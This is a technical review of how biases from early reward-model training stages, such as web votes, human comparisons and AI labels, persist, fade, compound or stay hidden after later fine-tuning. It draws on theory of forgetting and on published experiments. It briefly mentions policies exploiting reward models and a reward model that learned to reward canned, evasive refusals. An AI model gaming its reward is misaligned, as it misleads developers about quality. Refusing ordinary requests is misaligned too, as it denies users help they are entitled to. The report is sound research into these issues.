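# Do Biases from Early Reward-Model Training Stages Survive Later Fine-Tuning?

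## How reward models are trained in stages, and what it means for a bias to survive

A reward model is a language model retrained to score answers instead of writing them. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which should be higher for answers people would like better. Developers use these scores to train chatbots. The chatbot, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

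To build a reward model, a developer takes a language model already trained on a large body of text (the base model) and trains it further to score answers, often in several stages. These stages can use votes from web forums, comparisons that paid workers make between two answers, or comparisons that another AI makes. Any of these sources can introduce a bias, which is a systematic part of the score that tracks something the designers did not mean to reward, such as an answer's length, its dialect, or a value carried over from the base model. Whether a bias survives later training matters because every policy trained with the reward model learns from whatever bias remains.

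### From a pair of answers to a score

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the usual way to build a reward model. Engineers replace the last layer of a language model, which would normally pick the next word, with one that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. The layers below keep their weights from earlier training, and training continues from there.

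The training data are pairs, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The standard loss builds on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that the better answer wins:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{good}}-r_{\text{bad}})}}, \qquad L = -\log P = \log\left(1+e^{\,r_{\text{bad}}-r_{\text{good}}}\right)$$

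Suppose the better answer scores 1.5 and the worse one 0.5. The gap is 1, the predicted probability that the better answer is preferred is 73 percent, and the loss is 0.31. If the two scores are swapped, the probability falls to 27 percent and the loss rises to 1.31. The push that a pair gives to the scores equals the predicted probability of the wrong outcome, so it is larger when the model has the order wrong (0.73) than when it has the order right (0.27).

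The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding ten points to every answer would change nothing, and a bonus for a feature that both answers share cancels out. If a reward model gives long answers an undeserved half point, training on a pair of equally long answers therefore does not directly correct it.

The size of the gap between two answers' scores can also be read as a predicted probability that people will prefer one to the other, at least on familiar data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the AI developer Anthropic's account of an early assistant, compared these probabilities with human workers' choices. Reward models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness matched the choices very well, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were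 slightly under-confident. A half-point bias toward one of two otherwise equal answers raises the predicted preference for it from 50 to 62 percent.

### How the score steers a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the policy, scores them all and keeps the top one, without changing the policy's weights. Reinforcement learning does change the weights. In the variant that Wang and colleagues describe, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

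Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write out the policy that this process approximates:

$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,\exp(\beta\, r(x,y))$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)$ is the starting model's probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\beta$ sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A one-point bonus in reward multiplies an answer's odds against an equally good rival by about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and by about 20 when $\beta$ is 3, so a small bias in the reward can become a large one in the policy.

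### The 2022 recipe

The helpful-and-harmless pipeline of Bai and colleagues is a clear historical example of training reward models in stages. All the models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, went through the same three phases in the same order.

The first stage is language-model pretraining, in which the model only learns to predict text and nobody labels anything as good or bad. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, the Anthropic paper that set out the design, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained their models on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The data was mostly filtered web pages and internet books, and about a tenth was Python code.

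Web-vote pretraining, originally called preference model pretraining, came next. Askell and colleagues assembled comparisons from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. A dataset for this phase typically held millions of pairs, compared with thousands or tens of thousands for the final phase. They turned each pair of a better text A and a worse text B into two new pairs, one in which A labelled "good" should outscore A labelled "bad", and one in which B labelled "bad" should outscore B labelled "good". They explained that this helped because a model trained on full rankings may have to "unscramble" them later, which is a hypothesis about how one training stage affects the next.

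Human preference tuning came last. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two answers at every turn. In the helpfulness chats they picked the better answer, and in the harmlessness chats they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. The first batch had 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, and later batches added 74,000 for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmlessness.

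Bai and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, to 0.1 of the pretraining rate for the web votes and 0.01 for the human comparisons. They made a single pass over the data in each phase. The human comparisons, which were meant to teach the model what its designers wanted, therefore had the least data and the smallest updates. This makes it plausible that much of the earlier learning stayed in place, but it proves little, because a small weight change in the right direction can reverse a score.

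The first batch also influenced the second. A reward model trained on the first batch picked the best of several answers, usually 16, and workers compared its picks to produce the second. An early reward model could therefore affect the data used to train later ones, even though the team retrained from scratch at each of the later weekly updates.

### Mixing human and AI labels

*Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model. The labelling model, typically one that had only been pretrained, received a conversation, two answers marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 principles drawn at random. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers used the probabilities that the model assigned to (A) and (B) as the training target.

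When the labels are probabilities, the reward model learns from the labeller's confidence as well as its choice, because the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest where the score gap equals the log odds of the label. If the labeller favours (A) by 80 to 20, the target gap is 1.39. In a variant where the labeller reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The team got better results by clamping them between 40 and 60 percent, which limits the target gap for any one label to about 0.41.

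*Constitutional AI* did not add the new labels as a fourth stage, but combined 182,831 AI-labelled harmlessness comparisons with 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons to train one reward model. AI labels made up 57 percent of the comparisons. Because the model learns from both sources at the same time, neither can overwrite the other by coming later, and their relative numbers matter rather than their order.

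### What developers stack, mix or replace now

Web-vote pretraining is still in use. Wang and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, tuned them on human preference sets of 7,000 to 800,000 samples, and used the result in Qwen's internal RLHF pipeline. Other developers skip the web-vote stage and train an instruction-tuned model (one already trained to follow requests) on a single blend of preference data. According to *SteerRM* (2026), a study of bias in released reward models, the open Tulu 3 project made its reward model by training an instruction-tuned Llama model on a mix of public, synthetic and human-made preference data.

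The larger change is the move to generative reward models, which can still write text and use it to reason about an answer before giving a verdict. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) justifies the switch by citing evidence that such judges generalize better than Bradley-Terry models. Its developers trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on two sets of human preferences mixed with synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows the same recipe, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) keeps RLHF as a separate stage after two rounds of reinforcement learning on other tasks. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report on a model from the shopping company Shopee, describes a smaller version, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek that was trained as a judge on a fixed preference dataset and then frozen.

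*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops scalar reward models. For tasks without a checkable answer, the policy itself judges responses using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. The developers needed only a small set of human annotations.

A rubric is a list of criteria with weights. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) defines the reward as the sum of the weighted verdicts on these criteria, divided by the total positive weight. With weights of 3, 2 and −1, an answer that meets only the first and last criteria earns (3 − 1)/5, or 0.4. Some research set-ups don't train a judge. In *MatrixReward* (2026), an off-the-shelf Qwen model scores a smaller Qwen policy on rubrics that a DeepSeek model wrote.

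Scalar reward models are still used. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that they outperformed generative judges at 7 to 8 billion parameters, though generative judges improved more when scaled to 32 billion. *GLM-5* (2026), a Chinese model, was trained with a combination of fixed rules, outcome reward models and generative judges, because its developers found that outcome reward models give steadier signals but are easier for a policy to exploit. Training a generative judge also usually helps. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared trained and untrained judges of 4 billion parameters and found that policies under the trained ones reached higher peaks. For judges that reasoned first, however, this advantage had disappeared by late in training. The policy under the trained judge had fallen from a peak rating of 803 to 501, while the one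 under the untrained judge was at 542.

Pretraining followed by some kind of preference training is still the common pattern. A separate web-vote stage is optional, and developers tend to use human and AI labels together. The early stages also now cover more training than they once did. When NVIDIA builds a judge on a Qwen model, they include all of Alibaba's training of that model, including its instruction and preference training.

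*GLM-5* reports that training a policy on one objective after another can erode skills it learned earlier. To recover those skills, the final stage of its pipeline uses checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers. This evidence concerns desirable skills in a policy, and unwanted biases in a reward model may fade more or less easily. Using earlier checkpoints as teachers could in principle restore those biases too.

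### Weights and labels

A bias can reach the finished reward model through inherited weights or through inherited labels. If it comes through the weights, it is already in the base model and need not appear in the preference data. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading open reward models and found that those built on Google's Gemma ranked words such as "love" and "friends" higher than those built on Meta's Llama, which favoured words such as "success" and "skills". The difference remained even when the preference data and tuning were identical, and the researchers traced it to the word probabilities of the pretrained models. Bai and colleagues had earlier found that the gender biases of policies after RLHF correlated very strongly with those of the underlying language models. But a policy also starts from a language model and could have inherited the bias directly, so that correlation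 cannot show that the reward model carried it.

On the label route, the bias comes from the judgements, so even a reward model with a neutral base would learn it. The crowdworkers in the 2022 project often preferred answers with web links that did not work. In *Constitutional AI*, the researchers suspected that their earlier instructions to crowdworkers had produced data favouring evasive answers, and that their reward model had learned to reward canned refusals as a result.

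AI feedback connects the two routes by which bias reaches a reward model, its base model and its labels, because a bias in the labeller's weights passes through its labels into the next reward model. If the labeller and base model belong to the same family, both routes may introduce the same bias, and an experimenter cannot tell them apart by inspecting only the finished model. The experimenter has to change the base model while keeping the labels fixed, or change the labels while keeping the base model fixed. This is hard to do in *DeepSeek-V4*, where the policy and judge share one set of weights.

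### Four outcomes

Researchers can test for a bias by scoring pairs of answers that differ only in the suspect feature, such as the same advice in two dialects, and averaging the score gap. Suppose the gap is 0.8 after the early stage, and a control model that skipped the biased early stage but had the same later training ends with a gap of 0.1. The invented figures below show how each outcome would look in the model that had the biased stage.

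| Outcome | Gap after later training, ordinary test | Gap under other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Persists | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Washes out | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Compounds | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Masked | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Many real results will fall between the rows. A gap of 0.4, for example, would be partial persistence. The control matters most for identifying compounding. If the control model had also risen from 0 to 0.6, the later labels would have added their own bias to an unchanged early one. If the control hardly changes, as here, the early bias has made the model more sensitive to something in the later data.

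Masking is the hardest outcome to rule out, since nobody can test every condition where the bias might reappear. It makes sense to try other languages, longer conversations, and prompts unlike the training data. Researchers can also train the model briefly to see whether the bias returns faster than the control model acquires it.

It is also safer to divide the gap used to measure bias by the typical gap between good and bad answers at the same checkpoint. Otherwise, if a later stage doubles every gap, the bias will appear to double even though its size relative to real quality differences hasn't changed. A baseline also helps keep ordinary noise between words from being mistaken for bias. To look for gender bias in their reward models, Bai and colleagues scored sentences that combined 76 occupations with twelve matched pairs of gendered words, such as "mother" and "father". The score differences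 between genders were no larger than those between words for the same gender.

Finally, the test has to be independent of the reward. In *MatrixReward*, the Qwen model that supplied the training reward also judged the trained policies on all four benchmarks, so a bias in that model would raise both the reward and the benchmark results.

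## What theory predicts: when later training overwrites an early bias and when it cannot

A later training stage can correct a bias only if its data include examples that conflict with that bias. This condition can be stated exactly for a linear reward model, which represents each answer as a fixed list of numbers called features (such as length, accuracy and use of dialect) and scores it by a weighted sum of them. A bias is then a weight that should be zero but isn't. Real reward models are deep networks that learn their own features, so the linear results are a starting point, and some of them don't hold for deep networks.

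### How fast an error fades

Suppose an early stage leaves the model with weights $w_{\text{early}}$. A later stage then trains it by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss. With squared error as the loss, the path of the weights has an exact formula. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, analyse it for training that starts from zero, and it also covers fine-tuning if their weights stand for the change since the early stage. Along a data direction of strength $\lambda$, it gives

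$$w(\tau)-w_{\text{new}} = e^{-\lambda\tau}\,(w_{\text{early}}-w_{\text{new}})$$

Here $w_{\text{new}}$ is the weight that best fits the new data, and $\tau$ is training time (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate). The strength $\lambda$ is the average squared value of the new data along that direction. If $\lambda$ is zero, every weight along that direction fits the new data equally well, so training leaves the early weight unchanged.

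| Strength of the direction in the new data | Early error left at τ = 3 | Early error left at τ = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| λ = 0.1 | 74% | 5% |
| λ = 0 | 100% | 100% |

Ten times more training overwrites the early bias in the weakly tested direction but leaves the bias in the untested direction unchanged. For example, if no answer in the new data uses a dialect, the weight on dialect stays the same.

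A low learning rate has the same effect as short training. In this simple picture, the reduced learning rate that Bai and colleagues chose for human comparisons made each step count for a tenth as much training time as a web-vote step. Ali and colleagues also show that stopping at time $\tau$ closely resembles ridge regression, which trains to the end but adds a penalty of strength $1/\tau$ on large weights. The expected error of the early-stopped weights is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge. In fine-tuning, the equivalent penalty is on distance from the early weights, so a short final stage tends to keep the weights close to their earlier values.

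A direction can combine several features. Suppose length and detail always rise together by equal amounts in the new data. The early stage left a weight of 0.8 on length and none on detail, and fitting the new labels requires the two weights to sum to 1. Because the two features vary identically, gradient descent adds 0.1 to each weight, ending with 0.9 on length and 0.1 on detail. The model now fits the new data perfectly, but its length bias is larger than before. A model that started with both weights at zero would have ended with 0.5 on each. Revealing the difference requires test answers in which length and detail don't rise together, such as padded answers that are long but lack detail.

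### What a pair of answers can correct

The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss has a similarly simple form. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, derive it for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a linear reward model the same expression reduces to

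$$\text{change in } w \;\propto\; (1-P)\,(\phi_{\text{good}}-\phi_{\text{bad}})$$

where $P$ is again the predicted probability that the better answer wins and $\phi$ is an answer's list of features. A feature that both answers share drops out of the difference, so what counts is how much a feature varies within pairs. A dataset could contain thousands of long answers and thousands of short ones and still give no signal about length, if every pair matched them.

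Matching the two answers in each preference pair on length stops the data from teaching a new length bias, but it also leaves an old one in place. To remove an old bias, the two answers must differ in length, and length must not predict which is better. Suppose the model gives the longer answer an undeserved 0.8 points and the answers are otherwise equal. The push on the length weight is 0.31 upward when the longer answer wins and 0.69 downward when it loses. If each happens half the time, the average push is 0.19 downward, and training continues to lower the weight until the bias is gone.

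Bradley-Terry training also slows as the model learns to rank pairs correctly. How strongly a pair constrains the weights depends on $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 when the scores are equal and about 0.05 when the better answer already leads by three points. A direction that mattered early in training can therefore have a small effective $\lambda$ later. If some set of weights ranks every pair correctly, no finite weights minimize the loss, and the score gaps keep widening. A bias that stays at 0.8 then falls from 80 to 20 percent of the typical quality gap as that gap grows from 1 to 4, but it still determines which of two equally good answers scores higher.

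### Three stages in a row

For a single bias, the effect of a whole stage can be written in one line:

$$b_{\text{new}} = (1-\rho)\,b_{\text{old}} + \rho\,t$$

Here $b$ is the measured bias, $t$ is the bias in the new labels, and $\rho$ is the share of the old bias that the stage overwrites. In the squared-loss model, $\rho = 1-e^{-\lambda\tau}$, which increases with how much the feature varies in the new data and how long training lasts. The following numbers are invented.

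| Stage | ρ | t | Bias after the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web votes | – | – | 0.80 |
| Human tuning | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 |
| AI feedback | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.44 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.52 |

The bias falls and then rises in the last stage, because the AI labels are more biased than the model entering that stage. No stage amplifies the bias left by earlier stages. How much of the final bias of 0.52 comes from each stage is a separate measurement question.

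Each bias has its own $\rho$ in each training stage. The same human comparisons might overwrite most of a length bias but almost none of a dialect bias, because the answers being compared often differ in length but rarely in dialect.

The recursion also predicts that later training never increases the difference between the biased model and a control that skipped the biased stage, because each later stage multiplies that difference by $1-\rho$. An experiment that found an increase would refute this prediction and mean that the recursion leaves something out, possibly correlated features or a $\rho$ that depends on what the model learned earlier.

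### Why forgetting is selective

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on new data. Despite the name, theory and experiments both suggest that later training erases only some of what the network learned earlier, so early biases may survive.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, studied linear models with more weights than data points, trained on one task after another and run to convergence on each. Many sets of weights fit any one task perfectly, and gradient descent picks the set closest to where it started:

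$$w_t = w_{t-1} + X_t^{+}\,(y_t - X_t\,w_{t-1})$$

The matrix $X_t$ holds the new task's data, $y_t$ holds its labels, and the pseudo-inverse $X_t^{+}$ gives the smallest change that fits them. That change lies within the directions the new data cover. Everything in the remaining directions, called the null space, carries over unchanged, even after unlimited training.

How much a second task disrupts the first depends on the angle between the directions their data cover. For two tasks seen once each, the worst-case forgetting is

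$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta$$

which is about 0.015 at 10 degrees, 0.125 at 45 degrees and 0.015 again at 80 degrees. Tasks that overlap partly interfere most. Evron and colleagues note that this agrees with experiments in which deep networks forgot little when two tasks were very similar or very different. Order matters as well. They construct long sequences, with each task seen once, after which the model has lost almost everything it learned earlier. Repeating the tasks in a cycle or in random order avoids this, and forgetting then falls toward zero.

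These figures assume that one set of weights could fit every task. A bias usually breaks this assumption, since the same weights can't fit both web votes that reward length and human labels that don't. If two such datasets cover the same directions, the later one completely overwrites the earlier one once training converges. The angle results are therefore a better guide to how later training accidentally erases correct learning than to how it removes a bias. The null space result doesn't need this assumption, so it applies directly to biases.

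In deep networks, information can survive even when the output no longer shows it. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) tested this on image classifiers that had learned one set of categories and then another. After the networks had forgotten the first set, the study fitted a simple linear readout to their internal activations. For two common architectures, ResNet and VGG, this readout was only about one percent less accurate than the original network had been. The readouts scored between 76 and 80 percent, compared with 42 to 54 percent for a control that used random features. They also relied more on earlier layers than a readout fitted before the forgetting did.

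A reward model's score is a linear readout of its last layer, so something similar could happen there. Later training might remove a dialect bias from the score while the layers below still represent dialect and everything the model associated with it. A test of the score would then show no bias, even though a few biased labels could bring it back. However, the experiment used classifiers rather than reward models, and a model can represent dialect without preferring one dialect over another.

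### What the policy keeps from its base model

A policy can also keep an early bias without any help from the reward model, because of the penalty that holds it close to its starting model. The penalty is usually on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved. Taking logarithms of the solution that Christian and colleagues write out, and comparing two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt $x$, gives

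$$\log\frac{\pi_r(a|x)}{\pi_r(b|x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(b|x)} + \beta\,\big[r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big]$$

The trained policy inherits the base model's log-odds in full. If the base model favours $a$ by four to one and the reward model scores both options equally, the trained policy still favours $a$ by four to one. A larger $\beta$ does not shrink this inherited term, but it lowers the reward difference needed to cancel it, from 1.39 points at $\beta = 1$ to 0.46 at $\beta = 3$. If the reward model shares the base model's bias and scores $a$ half a point higher, the odds at $\beta = 3$ rise to about 18 to one. When the policy and the reward model are built from the same base model, its bias can therefore enter the trained policy twice, through the inherited log-odds and through the reward.

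The formula describes the policy and doesn't limit how far Bradley-Terry training can move a scalar reward model. It also doesn't apply directly to the implicit reward model that DPO defines. That reward is a multiple of the log ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and a fixed reference model's. When training starts from the reference model, the ratio is initially one, so every answer has a reward of zero. An audit of the implicit reward alone would therefore miss the preference that the policy inherited.

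A KL penalty does not guarantee that earlier training survives. Fernando and colleagues argue that it cannot prevent forgetting when the data change between stages. In practice, the penalty is computed only on the current stage's prompts, so behaviour on other prompts can drift.

### Two objectives, one after the other

Fernando and colleagues proved that training in sequence can fail even when the loss at each stage is convex, meaning that it has no false minima in which training could get stuck. Their model first trains on preferences with DPO and then on demonstrations, which are example answers to imitate. It computes scores that are linear in its features and turns them into probabilities with a softmax.

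The proof uses one weight, one preference pair and one demonstration. In the preference pair, the better answer has a feature value of −1.0 and the worse one −0.5, so the preference loss always falls as the weight decreases. The demonstrated answer has a value of 1.0 and its alternative 0.5, so the demonstration loss falls as the weight increases. The weight starts at zero, and each stage runs for the same large number of steps. The first stage pushes the weight down, and the second undoes this by bringing it back to zero or above. When the two losses count equally, their weighted sum ends at least 0.257 above the lowest achievable value, and longer training does not close the gap.

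The preference pair and the demonstration in this example have different prompts, so no label contradicts another. They conflict because the model's outputs for both prompts depend on the same weight. Training on a seemingly unrelated subject in a later stage can therefore reverse an early bias or create a new one.

If training alternates between the two losses at random, the gap shrinks toward zero, roughly as $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, answers from sequentially trained policies beat reference answers 57 to 66 percent of the time, and answers from alternating training did so 86 to 88 percent of the time. The theorem shows only that some datasets cause a lasting gap. Fernando and colleagues built theirs to conflict, and found some signs of inconsistency between their real preference and demonstration data, but less severe than in the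 constructed case.

When two training stages conflict directly, the later one tends to override the earlier one. This is bad for a developer who wants the model to keep what it learned in both stages, but helpful if the early stage taught a bias and the final data are clean. Mixing the clean and biased data instead leaves part of the bias in place.

### Elasticity and the objections to it

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models are elastic, meaning that further training after fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. If reward models were elastic in this way, a bias from a very large early stage could come back after a smaller stage had apparently removed it.

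Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a data compressor, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. They consider a large dataset $D_1$ (pretraining), a much smaller one $D_2$ (alignment, the training meant to make a model safe and helpful) and a still smaller disturbance $D_3$. As $D_3$ grows, the model compresses both $D_1$ and $D_2$ less well, but compression of $D_2$ worsens faster by a factor on the order of $|D_1|/|D_2|$. If pretraining used a thousand times as much data as alignment, compression of the alignment data would worsen roughly a thousand times as fast. They compare this with two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches more under the same pull.

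They tested two consequences, "resistance" and "rebound". For resistance, they fine-tuned models on three successive slices of data and saved a checkpoint after each. They then trained later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some margins were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. For rebound, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models given more of the initial training scored higher at first and fell faster before levelling off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data.

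The theorem has a serious gap when applied to training in stages. It describes a model trained on all three datasets together, so the large dataset is still present when the disturbance is added. A reward model in its final stage normally trains only on that stage's data, so the earlier data no longer directly affect its updates. The proof also assumes that the data follow a heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

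The experimental results could also have other explanations. In the rebound test, the second dataset trains the model towards the opposite behaviour, so the score could fall without a return to pretraining. In the resistance test, the earlier checkpoint's outputs may be easier to predict. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still builds on the idea of reversion, and identifies the training examples with the largest gradients as the most likely to trigger it.

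Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an account in which the size of the pretraining dataset does not appear. They split each change in a model's rate of good answers into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's own current outputs. In the simplest case, the rebound force on the choice of the next word is

$$-\,p\sum_i (q_i^{+})^2 + (1-p)\sum_i (q_i^{-})^2$$

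where $p$ is the probability of ending with a good answer, and $q^{+}$ and $q^{-}$ are the word probabilities within good and bad answers. Each sum of squares measures narrowness. It equals 1 if the model always uses the same word and 0.1 if it spreads its choices evenly over ten. Take a model that is 90 percent good and whose bad answers are spread over ten words. The force is −0.89 if its good answers all begin with the same word, but only −0.08 if they too are spread over ten.

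Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the second stage used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Models trained to behave badly also returned to normal after a few steps on benign data, so rebound worked in both directions. This also fits elasticity, because the starting point was the same pretrained model.

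Their strongest evidence comes from models that they trained on one kind of data and then reversed the training until behaviour matched that of the original model. They then measured how probable the first dataset still was. In one run of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on safety data, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 for a model that had skipped the first stage. After the reversal, it was −1.152 for a model with 128 steps of first-stage training and −1.041 for one with 1,024 steps. Models with longer first stages also relearned the first dataset faster. A pull toward pretraining cannot by itself explain why the length of the first stage mattered.

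If reward models behave the same way, an early bias could leave a trace that ordinary tests miss, and a later stage with similarly biased labels would restore it unusually fast. This is one way for biases to compound, but the recursion cannot describe it because $\rho$ does not depend on training history. For now this is an extrapolation, since both elasticity studies used models that write text. Huang and colleagues also derived their two forces only for supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and they checked that behaviour matched the predictions but did not measure the forces themselves. In addition, a new reward model inherits the pretrained representation but has a freshly added scoring layer, so it has no pretrained score to rebound to.

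### Where the linear picture fails

The linear results apply to a deep network only while its features stay almost fixed. Researchers call this the kernel regime, after the kernel, a table of how strongly training on one example changes the output for another. Evron and colleagues extend their results to deep networks under this condition. Huang and colleagues assume a relatively stable kernel during fine-tuning, though not during pretraining.

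When features change, the 100 percent in the table's bottom row is no longer guaranteed. Training on factual accuracy alters layers that also process dialect, so the dialect bias can shrink or grow even though no training pair varied dialect. Features learned in an early stage can also interfere with a later one, as in the "unscrambling" that Askell and colleagues suspected.

LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, limits later training in a different way. It leaves the original weight matrices fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to each. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-32 update has about 262,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1.6 percent. Some needed corrections may not fit into such an update, so a bias could persist even in a direction that the new data constrain well. The added matrices can still cancel an inherited preference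 in the score, even though the original weights stay fixed. When Christian and colleagues trained reward models with LoRA, the value gap between base models narrowed and then levelled off about a third of the way through. Either a mixture of strongly and weakly constrained directions or a limit on what LoRA can change would produce that shape.

Early stopping is also less predictable in practice than in the formula. Common optimizers such as Adam rescale each weight's updates by the size of its recent gradients, which can speed up learning in directions where plain gradient descent would barely change the weights. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks the trained weights. In full fine-tuning, this can gradually remove a bias even if no training data contradict it. In LoRA, weight decay shrinks the added matrices, which pulls the model back toward the base model, including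 any bias it had.

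## Experiments on reward models first trained on web votes

Two projects have trained reward models on web votes and then fine-tuned them on other preferences. Anthropic's 2021 study introduced the method, and Alibaba's *WorldPM* followed in 2025. Both studied reward models directly, so applying their findings here doesn't require extrapolating from policies or classifiers. Both also trained control models that skipped the web votes. However, they mostly measured accuracy, and an early stage can improve accuracy while also leaving a bias behind.

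### From votes to training pairs

Askell and colleagues built three sets of pairs. For Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, they scored each answer as $\log_2(1+\text{upvotes})$, rounded to the nearest whole number, and added a point if the asker had accepted it. An answer with a negative vote count scored −1. They then drew 5.8 million training pairs, each made up of two answers to the same question with different scores. The rounding excludes many pairs with similar vote counts. For example, answers with 5 and 10 upvotes both score 3, so they cannot form a pair unless exactly one was accepted.

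The 1.1 million Reddit pairs came from a hand-picked list of topic forums. Each pair was two comment threads that differed only in the last comment, and the thread whose last comment had more upvotes counted as better. The 1.4 million Wikipedia pairs compared a passage with its earlier version where an editor had reverted suspected vandalism, so the label reflects one editor's judgement rather than popularity. About 70 percent of the pairs in the combined set came from Stack Exchange.

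Votes depend on more than the quality of the text. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized experiment on a news-sharing site, in which a favourable earlier rating made further positive ratings 32 percent more likely and raised final ratings by 25 percent on average. Users tended to correct unfavourable earlier ratings. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) studies Stack Exchange itself. The researchers couldn't run an experiment there, so they used instrumental variables. This statistical method can estimate the effect of an author's reputation, for example, by using something that changes reputation without otherwise affecting the votes on a given answer. They estimated that an author's gold badges had 1.6 to 2.2 times as much effect on votes as ordinary regression suggested, and an answer's initial position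 on the page up to 1.9 times as much. The effect of early votes was smaller than ordinary regression suggested, by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

A comment's score also depends on when it was posted, because early comments are visible for longer. When Stanford researchers built a dataset of 385,000 Reddit preferences, they corrected for this by selecting pairs in which the later comment had the higher score. They warn that herding remains in the data, that the preferred comment is not always the more factual one, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western and English-speaking countries.

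These findings are about voters, but a reward model's input is only text, which doesn't include gold badges or an answer's position on the page. If badge holders write like everyone else, their extra votes are just noise in the labels. But if they write longer or more heavily formatted answers, the reward model can learn to reward that style, and some of the reputation effect becomes a style bias. The Reddit data may have let a model learn the reputation effect more directly, because Askell and colleagues labelled each comment with its author's alias. If aliases stayed the same across threads, a model could have learned which ones attract votes.

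Developers have noticed length bias more than any other bias from web votes. In *WebGLM*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 6-billion-parameter scorer on upvotes from question-and-answer forums, and in early tests it preferred longer answers to better ones. They fixed this in the data by cutting long answers to the median length for each question and discarding answers shorter than half the median, so no answer in a pair could be more than about twice as long as the other. They had no later human-preference stage, so their work does not show what would have happened to the bias if they had left it in.

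### Why rankings transferred worse than good/bad labels

Askell and colleagues fine-tuned their web-vote models on seven small datasets: human rankings of summaries, a test of picking the most sensible continuation of an event (HellaSwag), and five sets of ethical judgements. With only 500 fine-tuning pairs, web-vote pretraining clearly helped models above about a billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less.

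The web votes took two forms. The ranked form trained the model directly to score the more popular text higher. The good/bad form split each comparison into two pairs, which trained the model to judge whether the label "good" or "bad" suited a given text. Models pretrained on good/bad labels were on average 5 percentage points more accurate after fine-tuning on 500 pairs and 2 points more accurate after 5,000.

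This surprised some of the team, since reward models are meant to rank. Their "unscrambling" explanation is that ranked pretraining places every text on a scale of popularity, which the model has to undo if the next task ranks texts differently. Good/bad labels would leave a less rigid scale, so the model would have less to undo. If so, a model pretrained on rankings would for a while keep a preference that its final data contradict.

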